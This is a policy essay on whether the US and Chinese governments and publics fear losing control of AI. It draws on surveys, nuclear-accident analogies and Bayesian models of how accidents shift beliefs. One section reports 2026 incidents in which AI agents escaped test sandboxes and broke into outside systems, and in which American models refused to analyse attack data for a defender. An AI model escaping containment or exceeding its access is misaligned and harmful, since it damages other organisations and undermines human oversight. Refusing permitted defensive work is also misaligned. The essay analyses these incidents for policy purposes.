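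Sheehan traces one phrase from the advisers to Xi. In September 2021 an expert committee chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan called for ensuring that "AI is always under human control". Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. That same month, Xue and Andrew Yao joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. The shared wording shows that the scientists' language could reach Xi, though it doesn't prove that he meant the same thing by it.

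Direct contact continued in 2025. Three months after briefing the Politburo, Zheng Nanning warned at the Shanghai AI conference that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials there, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Contact with worried researchers does not by itself explain how worried a government is. The leading laboratories are American and their staff talk to officials constantly, yet Washington is not the most worried capital. Gao Wen's career also counts against that explanation. Gao, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 arguing that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. By 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility, and at the Hong Kong forum in December 2026 he opposed a general slowdown. He has known the argument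 for years, but how soon he expects the danger to arrive seems to have mattered more.

### Do leaders doubt dangers that would be inconvenient?

People tend to examine a claim more critically when they would dislike its implications, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed American Republicans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with one of two policy proposals. When the proposal was regulation, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise as much as the statement said. When it was a free-market solution, which participants found more welcome, 55% agreed.

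Taking loss of control seriously could require Trump to accept rules and risk the American lead, and Xi to accept foreign inspectors and slower growth, so both have a motive to find the evidence weak. Many Americans also rely on the belief that China will never slow down, because it excuses them from slowing down themselves. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls many conversations in which people in the industry said they were not China experts and then defended American strategy with claims about China. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from loose rules.

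Anyone can accuse anyone else of motivated reasoning, which is a problem for this explanation. Fear can be convenient too, for a company that wants to slow its rivals or a government that wants to look responsible. The explanation can be tested when acting on the risk becomes easier or harder but the evidence stays the same. If a leader dismissed loss of control even when the proposed remedy was popular and easy to adopt, motivated reasoning would be a poor explanation. Trump did sound more concerned in November, when the guardrails under discussion required little of American laboratories, but too much else had happened since September for this to be a clear test.

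### Which differences could evidence remove?

Evidence could do the most to resolve disagreement over whether superintelligence is coming. Both governments can measure how much AI research AI does by itself, and a leader who doubted that software could improve itself quickly would have to explain the results. Evidence could also correct misplaced trust in supervision. A Chinese laboratory could test whether its own best model can get around a shutdown order, and officials would find the result harder to dismiss than an American company's report.

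To be persuaded by evidence, officials must also trust its source. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers came to sincerely believe in climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. He thinks they will take AI safety seriously if they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Shared testing methods might help. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese laboratories have not systematically adopted American tests for dangerous capabilities, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations have become more similar to American and British ones.

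Evidence about AI would not change which country is ahead or how badly either needs growth, so the two governments would still have to bargain over rules. A better deal for the country that loses the AI race could persuade even an unworried state to match a pause. It might also weaken motivated reasoning, because leaders would have less to lose by admitting that the danger was real.

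## Do the American and Chinese publics differ?

The American and Chinese publics differ greatly in how much they like AI, but it is much less clear whether they differ in how much they fear losing control of it, because the large international surveys don't cover that. In the few polls on related questions, Americans favored pausing AI development more than Chinese respondents did, but neither American adults nor elite Chinese students saw AI as a leading threat to human survival. Public attitudes are also a poor guide to leaders' views, since Americans are much warier of AI than their president sounds.

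### What the large surveys found

The polling company Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI every year since 2022. In March and April 2025 it asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, includes Chinese results that Ipsos supplied but may not have published. *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay on Chinese opinion, reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar regional split in the 2026 survey, in which people in Asia and Latin America were more positive on average, and Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

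Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country. They asked each person how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". Some respondents answered about AI in general, and others about AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or chatbots and similar tools. Two short summaries of the study, published under the same title in 2025, give further figures for China (University of Melbourne and KPMG) and the United States (KPMG).

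The public relations firm Edelman ran an online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries from 17 to 27 October 2025. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) gives the main question as "How much do you trust the below technology?" Respondents answered on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust.

The table separates enthusiasm for AI, trust in the people who govern it, and belief that people could lose control of it.

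| Topic | Statement | Americans | Chinese | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Under 45% | Over 85% | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI |
| | I trust AI | 32% | 87% | Edelman |
| | I embrace the growing use of AI | 17% | 54% | Edelman |
| | I reject the growing use of AI | 49% | 10% | Edelman |
| | The benefits outweigh the risks | 35% | 69% | Gillespie and colleagues |
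| | The risks outweigh the benefits | 45% | 10% | Gillespie and colleagues |
| | I am at least moderately concerned about the risks | 75% | 67% | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Trust in those in charge | Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 29% | 69% | Gillespie and colleagues |
| | AI needs regulation | 72% | 63% | Gillespie and colleagues |
| | I trust my government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% | No figure given | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI |
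| | I trust government leaders to tell the truth about AI | 24% | Not asked | Edelman |
| Losing control | None | Not asked | Not asked | None of the three |

The two publics are closer on risk than on benefit. On a five-point scale, average concern about 13 risks was 3.4 in the United States and 3.1 in China, while average expectations of benefit were 3.1 and 3.7. TechRepublic's *State of AI in America* described the 75% of Americans in the table as "deeply concerned", but Gillespie and colleagues counted anyone who was at least moderately concerned. By the same measure, two-thirds of Chinese respondents were also concerned, though they mostly thought the benefits were worth the risks.

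The 13 risks did not include losing control of AI. The closest was system failure, and others included misinformation, deskilling and harm to the environment. Chinese respondents worried at least as much about losing jobs as about any of the other risks. Asterisk argues that optimism and fear can look identical among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who learns to use AI because they fear unemployment may look like an enthusiast in a survey. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 26% of Chinese respondents told Edelman that generative AI would leave people like them behind, compared with 54% of Americans.

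The difference in worry is also recent. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results with a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, when the average score for worry about AI was 2.6 in both countries. Two years later it had risen to 3.0 in the United States and fallen slightly to 2.4 in China, the only one of 17 countries where it fell.

### Trust in whoever is in charge

Survey comparisons of the two publics are weakest on trust in government. Edelman asked Americans whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI, but didn't ask this in China. The United States ranks last in Stanford HAI's chart of trust in governments to regulate AI, which omits China. A later poll for Google covered 21 countries but not China (Ipsos, 2026).

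The American figure varies between polls. In the spring of 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while 44% told the Pew Research Center that they trusted it to do so "effectively". The one-word difference and the different samples may explain this gap of 13 percentage points within one country.

Gillespie and colleagues asked people in both countries how confident they were that their government would develop and use AI in the public's interest. At least half of Americans had low confidence, while at least 65% of Chinese respondents had moderate or high confidence. The survey also found that 49% of Chinese respondents had heard of laws or policies on AI in their country, compared with 11% of Americans.

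Trust in AI may largely be trust in the people responsible for it. Across all 47 countries, belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions predicted trust in AI far better than concern about risks did (0.62 compared with −0.08, where zero means no link). A Chinese respondent who says they trust AI may therefore believe both that it is dangerous and that the government has it under control. Edelman (2026) found that general trust in institutions, averaged across business, government, media and charities, was 80% in China and 47% in the United States.

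### Extinction and a pause

Very few surveys have asked Chinese people directly about the most serious risks. In the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research centre, asked people in China what they thought of it. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that 27.4% of respondents supported the proposed pause and 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models, so at most about a third wanted either pause. Yet 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to the public.

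On 14 April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about a pause and estimated that 51% would support one and 25% would oppose it. Other American polls found more support. *Polls and surveys*, a list by the campaign group PauseAI, includes a Sentience Institute poll in which 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. These polls are old, and people who were judging GPT-4 might answer differently about the systems of late 2026.

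About a year after the open letter, another survey questioned students at leading Chinese universities. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that they were less keen on a pause than American adults, and that they rated misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

That ranking looks less complacent when compared with American answers. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and about 17% picked AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. The Chinese students also ranked existential risk third among their concerns about AI, after surveillance and misinformation. They apparently thought AI was dangerous but less likely to end humanity than the alternatives, which is roughly what most Americans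 thought.

So the evidence that the two publics differ is stronger for a pause than for extinction, but it comes from two polls with different samples. Someone who takes the danger seriously can also oppose a pause, for instance because they expect other countries to ignore the pause. The students may have reasoned this way, since 61% of them thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

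Americans who support a pause may not expect superintelligence soon. Stanford HAI reports on a forecasting study in which members of the American public disagreed with AI experts on most questions about capability, and expected slower progress in 71% of those disagreements. Their unease seems to come more from worries about jobs, elections and personal relationships than from fear of an AI that nobody could stop.

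### What distorts the comparison

Chinese respondents to online surveys are unusually well educated. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 76% of the Chinese sample had a degree, compared with 56% of the American one. The Chinese sample also overrepresented city residents, and only 10% of it was over 65, while the true share was 17%. In most countries, educated and younger people like AI more than others do.

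An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that only a fifth of Chinese adults have a degree, and that 35% of the rest think the benefits outweigh the risks, the same share as in America. About 80% of the graduates in the sample must then have held that view for its overall figure to be 69%. The figure for the whole country would be only 44%, not far above the American one. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries persisted when they controlled for age and education, so the real distortion is probably much smaller. But their less educated respondents had all joined an online survey panel, and may differ from villagers who would never join one.

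Chinese respondents may also be careful about criticising something the government promotes. If they privately shared American views, just over half of those who disagreed with the official line would have had to hide it to raise the figure on benefits and risks from 35% to 69%, and about four-fifths would have had to do so to raise trust in AI from 32% to 87%. That seems like a lot of people hiding their views on a questionnaire about consumer technology, so caution probably explains only part of the gap. It could explain much more of the gap on questions about whether the government's own safeguards are adequate.

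Questions about products are easier to translate than questions about catastrophe. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators put their questions into each language and back into English, which catches outright mistakes. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* says that the student survey used questions translated from Western surveys so that the answers could be compared. But SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally "survival risk", and someone could easily use the phrase about a struggling business. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is just as broad.

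People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Edelman asked respondents how much they trusted various people to tell the truth about generative AI. Chinese respondents gave online influencers 84%, almost the same as the 87% they gave AI researchers, while Americans gave influencers 27% and researchers 53%. Every group in the Chinese survey scored between 80% and 88%. Either Chinese respondents trust nearly everyone or they tend to choose high numbers, and either would inflate their reported trust in AI.

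Questions that force people to choose between two predictions avoid this problem, because they offer no high number to pick. Edelman still found large gaps on those questions. For example, 71% of Chinese respondents and 40% of Americans expected generative AI to improve most people's working lives. The difference in enthusiasm is therefore probably real, but smaller than the 55-point gap in trust suggests.

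### Does public opinion reach the leaders?

American voters can punish politicians who ignore them, but only if they care enough about AI to vote on it. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI cites, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. The first group was larger in every state, and party made little difference. But more than a third were unsure, which suggests that many people had not thought much about it. Trump can't run for president again, so voters would have to influence him mainly through Congress.

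Voters may also slow AI down for reasons unrelated to losing control. Ipsos found that more Republicans opposed building data centres than supported it, though they were more favourable than Democrats. If local opposition delayed a large American project, Beijing could wrongly conclude that Washington had become afraid of superintelligence.

China's leaders don't face national elections, but they follow public opinion closely. Officials monitor social media, run complaint hotlines and commission surveys, partly to find discontent before it spreads. This works best for grievances people already have, such as losing work to AI, and fear of unemployment seems to have reached senior officials. A runaway superintelligence hasn't harmed anyone yet, so officials have no complaints about one to track.

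Censorship makes the monitoring less reliable. Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. China's leaders also influence public opinion. SOAS China Institute asks how far the Chinese state would share a gloomy view of existential risks with its people, and an official campaign about the danger could change survey results quickly. A sudden rise in Chinese public concern might therefore show that the leadership had changed its mind, whereas a similar rise in the United States would show much less about the president's views.

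Far fewer people in the United States than in China embrace the growing use of AI (17% versus 54%). These attitudes don't predict the leaders' positions, since Trump talks about winning and resists global rules, while Xi calls for human control of AI and Chinese regulators warn of power-seeking machines. The surveys mostly measure how people feel about products they use, while the two leaders are talking about national power and political control.

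Public opinion could still affect whether the two governments can keep an agreement. Patell and Guest doubted that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. But 72% of Americans want AI regulated for their own reasons, so a president who abandoned an agreed limit might anger voters who didn't care how China reacted. Xi would face less of this pressure. He would probably also face little public resistance to accepting limits, since most Chinese respondents want regulation too and 85% of the students wanted the government to provide it.

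## Would an AI accident bring the two sides' views closer?

An accident would bring the two governments' views closer only if both accepted the same explanation for it. Otherwise their views could move further apart, because each would interpret the accident to fit what it already believed. After nuclear accidents and crises, rival governments agreed to warn each other much more readily than they agreed on how dangerous the technology was. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar result so far.

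### How one accident can push beliefs apart

Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and does serious damage before engineers stop it. Washington was already 60% convinced that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. It thinks such an accident had a 30% chance of happening if that is true and a 10% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, its belief should rise to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.1\times0.4}\approx 82\%$$

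Beijing was only 20% convinced. It accepts the figure of 30%, but its alternative explanation is that American engineers are careless, and it thinks careless engineers had a 60% chance of causing such an accident. Its belief should therefore fall to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.6\times0.8}\approx 11\%$$

The gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 71, although both governments saw the same news and reasoned correctly from it.

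Beijing now has more reason to think that American laboratories are dangerous and less reason to worry about its own. Under the sabotage rule, it might become more willing to attack an American project while seeing no need to slow down at home.

### What agreement would take

Three things would help the two governments converge: a cause they both accept, evidence they can both examine, and similar accidents in both countries.

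Suppose an investigation that both governments trust finds that the American laboratory followed the best available procedures. Beijing can no longer blame carelessness, so it adopts Washington's figures of 30% and 10%. Beijing's belief rises from 20% to 43%, but Washington's still rises to 82%, so the gap barely narrows. Two governments that start far apart would need several accidents to reach similar views, even if they interpreted each one identically.

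| Accidents with an agreed cause | Washington's belief | Beijing's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| One | 82% | 43% |
| Two | 93% | 69% |
| Three | 98% | 87% |

Such an investigation would be hard to arrange. The records that could rule out carelessness would also reveal what the model can do and where the laboratory's security is weak. An American company would hesitate to give them to Chinese investigators, and the investigators would have little reason to trust a summary in their place.

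An accident in China could help even if the two governments disagree about its cause. Suppose each government blames carelessness for the other's accident but not for its own. After one accident in each country, Washington's belief would be 69% and Beijing's 27%. They would still be about as far apart as at the start, but both would be more worried. This assumes that each government is honest with itself about an accident at home, but it could instead blame one bad company or a foreign saboteur.

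### Three reactor accidents

Rival powers have blamed each other's carelessness for nuclear accidents. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, Soviet commentators tended to blame capitalist profit-seeking. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, Americans pointed out that the Soviet design was unstable at low power and lacked the strong containment building of American reactors. The Americans were right about the design, but even a correct explanation of a rival's accident can discourage a government from asking what might go wrong at home.

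It also took years to settle what caused the Chernobyl accident, and governments trying to learn from an AI accident might not have that long. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That August, Soviet scientists gave the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna an unexpectedly frank account, which mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, six years after the accident, the agency's safety advisers revised their report and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

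They agreed on notification much faster. Within five months of the explosion, the agency's members adopted a convention requiring countries to promptly report any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. They didn't have to agree whether nuclear power was safe, and other governments continued to disagree about that. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, while neighbouring France kept building them.

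In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. Governments again had much the same information but responded differently.

| Country | Response to Fukushima |
|---|---|
| Japan | Had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, and later restarted some |
| Germany | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| China | Stopped approving new plants, inspected existing ones, and resumed approvals in late 2012 |
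| United States | Ordered safety improvements, and in 2012 approved its first new reactors in decades |

Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, who had recently extended the lives of German reactors, said Fukushima changed her mind about nuclear power because it happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. She could no longer blame such accidents on incompetence. But a Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's owner and its regulators, so a government that wanted to blame carelessness could cite the inquiry.

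China's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident may be the best guide to what Beijing would do after an AI accident. It treated Fukushima as an engineering problem, paused its reactor programme for about a year and a half to check its designs, and then resumed. However, China didn't have to worry that another country would dominate it by finishing first, as it might if it paused AI development.

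### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war after the Americans discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers weren't sure whether Moscow had ordered the attack. The same day, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Khrushchev complained that his forces could have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Each leader had reason to fear that his own forces might start a war he didn't want.

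The Cuban missile crisis came much closer to meeting the three conditions than the reactor accidents did. The leaders faced the same danger at the same time, and neither could blame all of it on the other's incompetence. In 1963 their governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests.

But the arms race continued. Soviet leaders felt they had backed down because they were weaker, and they built long-range missiles rapidly over the following years. The crisis didn't persuade China either. Beijing accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending the missiles and of surrender for removing them, and it tested its own bomb two years later.

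Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that nuclear war was a real danger, and only had to learn from the Cuban Missile Crisis how easily one could begin. A government unworried about losing control of AI would have to learn from an accident that the danger was real.

### The escapes of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but didn't name the source. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (ChinaTechNews, *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The models had escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet. They were looking for information that would help them do better in a cybersecurity test (ChinaTechNews, *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI said the agents had not compromised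 customer data. It paused part of its testing and added safeguards.

Rowe's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected such attacks to become more common as models got better at hacking. OpenAI soon disclosed two similar incidents. In one, someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left a model connected to the internet. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. Xinhua's *白宫为何召集美国人工智能企业开会* (2026) gave its Chinese readers a full account of these disclosures.

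The next case involved a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a test sandbox from the British government's AI Security Institute. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, notes that, unlike the American models, K3 did not try to break into other companies' systems. Frontier's head, Yaron Singer, said that K3 lacked the necessary guardrails. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model or the sandbox's configuration was to blame.

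K3 was not especially good at hacking. In a British and American study in July, it scored 32.2% for hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its escape could mean that even a middling model is hard to contain, or that the sandbox was easy to leave.

Similar incidents have occurred with both countries' AI, but each can be explained in either of the two ways given in the opening example. People also stopped the agents fairly easily, which puts these escapes at the bottom of the scale that Stix and colleagues propose for loss of control.

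### What each capital made of them

The White House was monitoring the Hugging Face incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). American officials were harsher about China that week. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to make K3, and Washington was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

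On 23 July, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said Beijing opposed politicising technology, but he was responding to the theft accusation, not the escape. State media said more about the escape. *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), a People's Daily article for Japanese readers, compared the escape to the film *The Terminator* and credited a Chinese model with helping to deal with it.

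Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to analyse data from the attack. Leading American models had refused the task because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, cites one Chinese expert who blamed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI and another who called for the two countries to cooperate on monitoring risks and responding to them. Some Americans concluded that strict guardrails could drive customers to Chinese companies, according to *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026).

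People on both sides used the escape to support arguments they were already making about open models, guardrails and trade. Few of these arguments were about whether AI is inherently hard to control.

China's latest safety framework, published in September, did address that. It warns about models breaking out of test environments, in terms that closely match what happened in July, and treats such escapes as a risk of AI in general. At least one Chinese regulator therefore seems to have learned something about AI from an American accident, although the security minister was still presenting American models mainly as a hacking threat.

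### Did policy move?

On 4 August, White House officials met the leading American AI companies to discuss a new framework for testing models. The framework would allow a company to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to selected partners. Yicai's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), a Chinese business report, called this a marked change for an administration that had favoured deregulation.

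The escapes can't explain most of that turn, because Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June, with a 60-day deadline, weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. Officials had already stepped up their work on AI security in April, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) says only that the escapes made the work more urgent. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that members of Congress still called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

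The framework might not have prevented the July escape. Companies can refuse to take part, and Trump's order rules out compulsory licensing. The escape also happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a review just before release could have come too late. The government will test only closed models, so an American model with open weights like K3's would be exempt.

Washington is keeping its benchmarks secret, which makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but secrecy also means Beijing can't use the results as evidence about how hard AI is to control. Both governments might find it easier to accept findings from a third country. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

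In China, too, most of the relevant policy was already under way. Regulators had issued their guidelines for AI agents in May. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, AsiaOne reports. He may have had the escapes in mind, but Chinese officials had already promised faster work on an AI law before then.

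The companies may have changed their position more than either government did. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, partly because of past incidents, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. They had seen the evidence from their own laboratories firsthand, so they couldn't easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda.

### Would a worse accident slow the race?

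A warning shot is an AI accident serious enough to alarm governments but not so serious that they can't respond. Tan's examples include a trading agent that sets off a global financial crash and a system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the grid. Tan disagrees with the many people who hope that such a "Chernobyl moment" would make rivals cooperate. The accident wouldn't slow a winner-takes-all race, Tan argues, because an uncontrolled AI would ruin both states whichever of them deployed it.

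An accident could even speed up the race if a government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose deployment costs 1, ruin would be a loss of 5, and Beijing thinks either country would have an 85% chance of keeping control. It would deploy once the AI was worth 1.18. After an accident at an American laboratory, Beijing lowers its estimate for the Americans to 80% but keeps its estimate for itself at 85%. It would now deploy once the AI was worth 0.88, because it sees a greater risk of ruin if the Americans go first.

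Tan assumes that warning shots change beliefs about how bad ruin would be. One objection is that an accident would surely also change beliefs about how likely people are to keep control, and those beliefs do affect when a state deploys in Tan's model. If Beijing cut its estimate of the chance of keeping control to 60% for both countries, it would wait until the AI was worth 1.67. But if it still thought itself slightly safer, at 60% against 55% for the Americans, it would deploy at 1.25, which would cancel most of the delay.

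Timing also matters, because Tan's states are already racing, whereas a warning shot might come years earlier. Judging by Abraham and colleagues' model, this could make a large difference. In the earlier example, a country that accelerated alone gained 0.3. If an accident convinced both countries that they would lose 0.4 by accelerating, instead of 0.1, mutual restraint would become stable. If it convinced only one, both would still accelerate. An early accident could therefore prevent a race if both governments learned the same lesson from it.

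Tan also describes ways an accident could help. Governments might respond by requiring developers to put down a deposit that they would lose if they deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, a liability of 10 raises the threshold for deployment from 1.18 to 2.94. Governments might also agree to share the winner's gains, or to let inspectors check how close each side was to deployment. If inspectors confirmed that a rival was far behind, the leader could slow down without much risk of losing. Near the end of the race, though, a side that learned from inspections that it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

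The liability scheme would be hard to apply between great powers, since no regulator could collect a deposit from Washington or Beijing. Even within the United States, MIT Technology Review found, gaps in state AI laws left regulators relying on consumer protection rules and lawsuits after the 2026 attacks.

Tan is probably right that fear alone won't stop two states that are close to deployment, and the arms race after the Cuban missile crisis supports that. The argument is much weaker for an accident that happens before either state is ready to deploy, because it can still change each state's estimate of its chances of keeping control and the rules it will accept.

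### The incident channel

The clearest joint step since the escapes is the channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced it before the two leaders met. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

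For now the channel seems to be little more than an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. Yang (2026) points out in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the channel has no permanent technical staff. Bessent and He mainly handle economic relations, so they would need specialists to explain what a runaway agent was doing.

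By 17 November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the receiving side should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. They seem to have published nothing since to settle these points. The incidents of 2026 show that the reporting threshold could make a large difference. In one, which OpenAI also disclosed, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June.

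| Incident | If they report any escape from a test | If they report only break-ins to outside systems | If they report only threats to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's model in the Medicare service | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | No | Probably not |

Yang reports that Washington proposed the channel for incidents that reach the level of national security. Under that standard, it might have carried no messages in 2026. A lower threshold would give each government much more evidence about how often AI escapes, but also more information about its rival's weaknesses. A worried government might report small escapes that an unworried one would consider ordinary software faults, and could then mistake its rival's silence for concealment.

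Bessent said that each government would report serious incidents involving its own models, but open-weight models also make this difficult. An American company reported K3's escape, and because the model's weights are public, an accident with it could happen anywhere. Beijing might learn about an accident with a Chinese model after Washington does.

A direct line can still be valuable in a crisis. In June 1967, during a war in the Middle East, President Johnson used the Moscow hotline to explain that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet leaders wouldn't mistake them for an attack. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That threshold is much clearer than the AI channel's. A line also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States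 shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

An AI accident would be particularly easy to misread. Several days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those days preparing to retaliate against the American government. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

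Washington might not convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident just by saying so. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that Washington would claim an accident 90% of the time if it were innocent and 60% of the time if it were guilty. The claim would raise Beijing's belief in an accident only from 50% to 60%. Suppose Washington also sends technical records, which an innocent government would send half the time and a guilty one only 5% of the time. The records alone would raise Beijing's belief from 50% to 91%.

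Those records could also help Beijing judge whether the Americans had been careless or the AI had been hard to control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that omit sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. Even a general description of how an agent had behaved would let Chinese laboratories check whether their own models did the same thing.
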